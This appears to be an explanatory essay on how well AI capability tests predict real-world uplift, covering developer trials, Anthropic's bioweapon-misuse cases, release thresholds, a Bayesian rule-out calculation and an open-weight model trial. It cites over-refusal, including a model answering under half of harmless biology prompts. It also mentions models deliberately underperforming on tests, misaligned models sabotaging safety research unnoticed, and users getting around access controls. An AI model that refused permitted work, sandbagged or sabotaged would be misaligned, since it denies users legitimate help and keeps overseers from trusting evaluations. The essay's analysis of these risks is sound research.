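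Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues see this as some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs correctly would pass much of this work, even though a project's maintainers would send it back. The developers in the trial knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general.

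METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, the estimate moved in the direction that rising benchmark scores would suggest, but METR calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the change. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, and AI likely saves more time than estimated.

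Even a well-run trial leaves more uncertainty than its own interval suggests. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if average effects varied between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeats of the original trial could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that this progress is also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). No comparable trial has measured how much today's models speed up these developers.

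Other evidence suggests that some of the gain does not carry through to finished work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents made programmers more productive but that output rose by less, because colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more revisions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

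Asking users how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial, but it is a doubtful substitute because the original developers misjudged how much AI helped them. In a 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. METR also distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they choose now, and uplift in the value of their work. These can differ a lot, so anyone who proposes a correlate of uplift has to say which one it should predict.

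A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to what validation requires. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason people gave for avoiding the earlier study. If researchers tested several more models on the same task, they could plot the speed-up against benchmark scores.

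Such a series might be affordable in software. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each, though its design would only estimate how long people take without AI. Testing fifteen models would then cost about $150,000, less than a tenth of the price of one Active Site trial. A strong correlation in software wouldn't prove that biology benchmarks predict laboratory uplift, because laboratory work also requires manual skill. But if scores failed to predict uplift even in software, they would be hard to trust in biology.

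### Reported biological misuse

SecureBio ranks incidents highest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

In two of the cases, the research aimed to change how viruses spread or cause disease. In one, a group asked for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, for work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests, but Claude later gave editorial help with some of the group's research documents. In the other, a researcher planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an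 hour. The last two cases involved venom and toxin projects with largely medical aims.

Anthropic thinks these cases show that researchers linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use work and get around its access controls to use Claude for it. It doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

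Readers disagreed about how alarming this is. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, and armed forces study disease to protect their troops. Scientists might hide their identity because the work is secret, or because they want the best tools and live in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer them. To judge, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institution, and any other signs of a weapons programme. Without that information,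 the evidence isn't enough to support Weber's reading.

The cases are also poor data on uplift. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got limited, mainly clerical help, partly because the filters had confined the work to older, weaker models. It supported this estimate with what it already knew about those models' abilities, so using the case to check whether capability tests predict uplift would be circular.

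Claude more clearly helped with the orthopoxvirus application, since an hour is very little time to write a full proposal. But the applicant's laboratory already had high-containment facilities, and its scientists could presumably have written the proposal themselves, more slowly. Claude made a difference only if the work gets funding it would otherwise have missed or starts sooner, and Anthropic may never find out whether it did. The effect of Claude's refusals is just as hard to evaluate, because the platform used by the chikungunya group could turn to other companies' models.

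Anthropic also picked these five cases as illustrations, so they can't show how common such use is. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search would miss a lone novice. The five cases do show that trained scientists with working laboratories want this kind of help, but the laboratory trials so far have tested only beginners.

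## Release decisions based on dangerous capability tests

Developers have to base release decisions on tests that no one has yet validated. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had results that did not establish whether a new model was dangerous, and both added stronger safeguards anyway.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these protections, but the company had started preparing because it thought later models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold for ASL-3. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it still had not determined whether the model needed the protections, but it could not rule that out, as TechRepublic's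 *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release with ordinary protections only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, so an inconclusive result had the same consequence as a bad one. This is why Opus 4 got stricter protections even though its result in the planning trial was below Anthropic's limit.

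The protections include classifiers that block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop users from getting help with a long series of tasks, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

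In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability in biology. It still treated the system as High as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 in August.

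Neither decision is evidence that the model was dangerous, since both companies acted because they were uncertain.

### Thresholds in words instead of scores

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. Such a threshold does not specify what test result would show that a model has reached it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon of that kind. This means that a well-funded team could do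 with the model what, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A direct test of the second threshold would have to compare well-funded expert teams with and without the model, which would be far more demanding than any of the trials with novices.

Anthropic does not rely on a test score alone to decide whether a model has reached either threshold. Its first policy, from 2023, used tests fixed in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests kept changing. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

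Anthropic's current policy puts a number on one threshold, for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress ran at double its normal rate. But this measures what happens in the world rather than test performance, and Anthropic has already revised the definition twice in 2026 because it was hard to apply.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closer to specifying scores. OpenAI sets "indicator" levels for automated tests in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence, including any deeper studies, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework doesn't give a biology score that would settle whether a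 model has High capability.

Leaving release decisions to judgement makes sense when nobody knows how well a score predicts harm, but it makes companies hard to hold accountable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

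### What a negative result rules out

The formulas for diagnostic tests show what a developer would need to know to rely on a poor score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
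|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 harmless models | 180 | 720 |

Of the 270 models that test positive, 90 are dangerous, so a positive result means a 33% chance of danger. Two alarms in three are false, even though the test is fairly good. For a negative result,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{10}{10 + 720} \approx 1.4\%$$

A model that the test clears has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before testing, so the test is useful for ruling out danger. But if the testers use poor prompts or the wrong tools, the test might catch only 60% of dangerous models. It would then miss 40 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 10. Of the 760 models it cleared, 40 would be dangerous, or 5.3%.

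The remaining chance of danger also depends on the starting estimate. If earlier models had come close to the threshold and the developer put the chance of danger at 30%, a negative result on the well-run test would leave a 5.1% chance. That is almost as high as the chance left by the badly run test when the starting estimate is 10%. A negative result can therefore become less reassuring as models improve, even if the test stays the same.

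A second test helps much only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two negative results from well-run tests with independent errors would lower the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from 10% to about 0.2%. If both tests used the same weak prompts, or the model deliberately underperformed on both, the second result would add very little.

The calculation is useful even though nobody can measure a real test's sensitivity, because it requires anyone who relies on a low score to state how often they think the test would miss a dangerous model.

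### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A 1.4% chance of danger may or may not be acceptable, depending on what each mistake would cost. SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a model is far worse than wrongly flagging one, and that decisions about AI and biology must therefore tolerate more uncertainty than drug approval does. Let $k$ be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, divided by the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when the probability of danger $p$ satisfies

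$$p \times k > 1 - p \qquad\text{or}\qquad k > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| What the developer knows | Chance of danger | Safeguards are worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 33% | 2 false alarms |
| No test result | 10% | 9 false alarms |
| Negative result, weak elicitation | 5.3% | 18 false alarms |
| Negative result, good elicitation | 1.4% | 72 false alarms |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a negative result justifies release without the safeguards, however well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. If it is 50 times as bad, the decision depends on the quality of the elicitation. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should add safeguards whatever the result, so the test can't change that decision, though it may help the developer choose which safeguards to use.

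Most dangerous models would never contribute to a catastrophe, so the cost of a miss is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the model leads to one. That may be less than 72 times the cost of inconveniencing some biologists, even though a pandemic itself would cost more. If an unprotected dangerous model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion. If safeguards cost users and the developer $20 million, $k$ would be 50, and the choice would depend on elicitation. Other plausible guesses would put $k$ well above or below 50.

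The table also assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevented only half, every figure in the last column would double. Safeguards can leave some of a model's use uncovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, to April 2026.

### The cost to legitimate research

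Biologists bear much of the burden of a false alarm. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same methods, and Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its classifiers might sometimes affect legitimate queries. The objection to precaution based on unvalidated tests is that it is sure to burden many people, while the harm it is meant to prevent may not exist. The burden can be substantial, as when Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer than half of BioTIER's harmless or borderline prompts.

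Malicious users are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly blocks legitimate ones. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that blocks 95% of malicious users and 1% of everyone else would block about 1,050 legitimate users for each malicious one.

Training a model to refuse involves a similar tradeoff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a stage of safety training in which refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% while helpful answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage reversed part of the rise in refusals and most of the drop in helpful answers. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests across all subjects, but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones.

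Defenders of precaution reply that a developer can quickly loosen a filter but can't undo an attack. The developer can also exempt people it has vetted from the filter, and Anthropic's plans include such exemptions for trusted users. Waiting for validated tests would also have a drawback, since the trials needed to validate even one benchmark could take years, and developers would release many more models in that time.

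This is a good reply for models that a company runs on its own computers, provided the company loosens the safeguards when the evidence allows. Anthropic's current policy promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. That may be right for today's much stronger models, but the company still hasn't stated what result would lead it to relax them. Developers could answer the objection better by publishing how many legitimate requests their filters block and what evidence would change their minds.

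### Beam compared with another open model

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on filters or withdraw the model later. In November 2026, Reflection reported a human trial that it had used to help decide whether to release Beam's weights.

Twenty people took part, all with non-scientific backgrounds and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used the open-weight model Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They could use only the assigned model and had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had already reconstructed and described in print. A specialist graded the plans on 14 weighted pass-or-fail items, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far each plan succeeded through the stages in order.

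| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. If three of the twenty people would have scored above zero with either model, there was a 50% chance that at least two of them would be in the Kimi K3 group. Reflection accepts that the difference is not statistically significant and calls it a slight safety advantage for Beam in this sample.

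It then concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, which is too strong. No group worked with only the internet, so the trial didn't measure uplift for either model. A task on which 17 of 20 people score zero also can't separate the models well. The one score of 56 is the most worrying result in the study. If one novice in ten could score that high with Beam, a group of ten would still contain no such person about 35% of the time.

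Refusals could also explain part of any real difference. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. The two models had similar knowledge by some measures, with Beam scoring 61% and Kimi K3 60% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, though Kimi K3 did better on World Class Biology. A user with the weights can train refusals away, so any reduction in assistance that comes from refusals might not last. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines addressed this before releasing its Inkling models, by training versions to comply with harmful requests and running its tests on those.

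### Total and marginal risk

Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 changes the question that the trial can answer. Let $R(S)$ be the risk when the public has access to a set of models $S$, and let $R(\varnothing)$ be the risk with no AI models at all. Then

$$\text{total risk from AI} = R(S + \text{Beam}) - R(\varnothing) \qquad\qquad \text{marginal risk} = R(S + \text{Beam}) - R(S)$$

An internet-only control group helps estimate the first quantity, and a group with Kimi K3 helps estimate the second. Reflection's safety framework uses the second, rating a risk "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam received that rating for biological weapons.

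The argument for the marginal standard is that it describes the effect of the release decision. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3, so an attacker who couldn't get Beam would use Kimi K3 instead, and withholding Beam would deprive legitimate users of it for little gain in safety. Anthropic makes a related argument in its current policy, that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

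However, "no worse than Kimi K3" is reassuring only if Kimi K3 is fairly safe, and a marginal comparison doesn't test that. The comparisons can also form a chain. Outside testers found that Inkling added no meaningful risk beyond existing open models, and Reflection then used Inkling as one of the models it compared Beam against. If each developer in such a chain treats a 10% increase in risk as immaterial, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6.

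A new model can also add risk without scoring higher than the old one. A user can ask both models and compare their answers, or turn to one when the other refuses. Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computation of many similar models, according to Reflection, so more people could afford to run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that decisions to release weights should rest on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, not on precedent alone.

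The marginal standard is reasonable for judging a single release when an equally capable model is already public and cannot be withdrawn. It works poorly for judging whether the whole field is safe, and it gives no guidance to the first developer that releases the weights of a more capable model. Anthropic's policy covers both marginal and absolute risk. The company may use a marginal argument, but if that argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve. The company must also state in its regular risk reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

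### An outside judgement of Anthropic's evidence

METR has reviewed how well these risk reports support their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. A misaligned model might pursue harmful aims of its own, for instance by sabotaging safety research inside the company. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out sabotage unnoticed. Arguments about the risk of a person using a model to build a weapon also begin with what the model can't do.

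Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

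In the rule-out calculation's terms, the reviewers thought the chance of danger was small before testing but doubted the test's sensitivity. Such a low-risk verdict depends more on the initial estimate than on the test, so it will weaken as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their doubts don't apply directly to biology, because low scores are harder to trust from a misaligned model, which might try to hide what it can do, than from an honest model tested on its knowledge of virology.

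METR had more access when it later reviewed a different section of the same report, which covers AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
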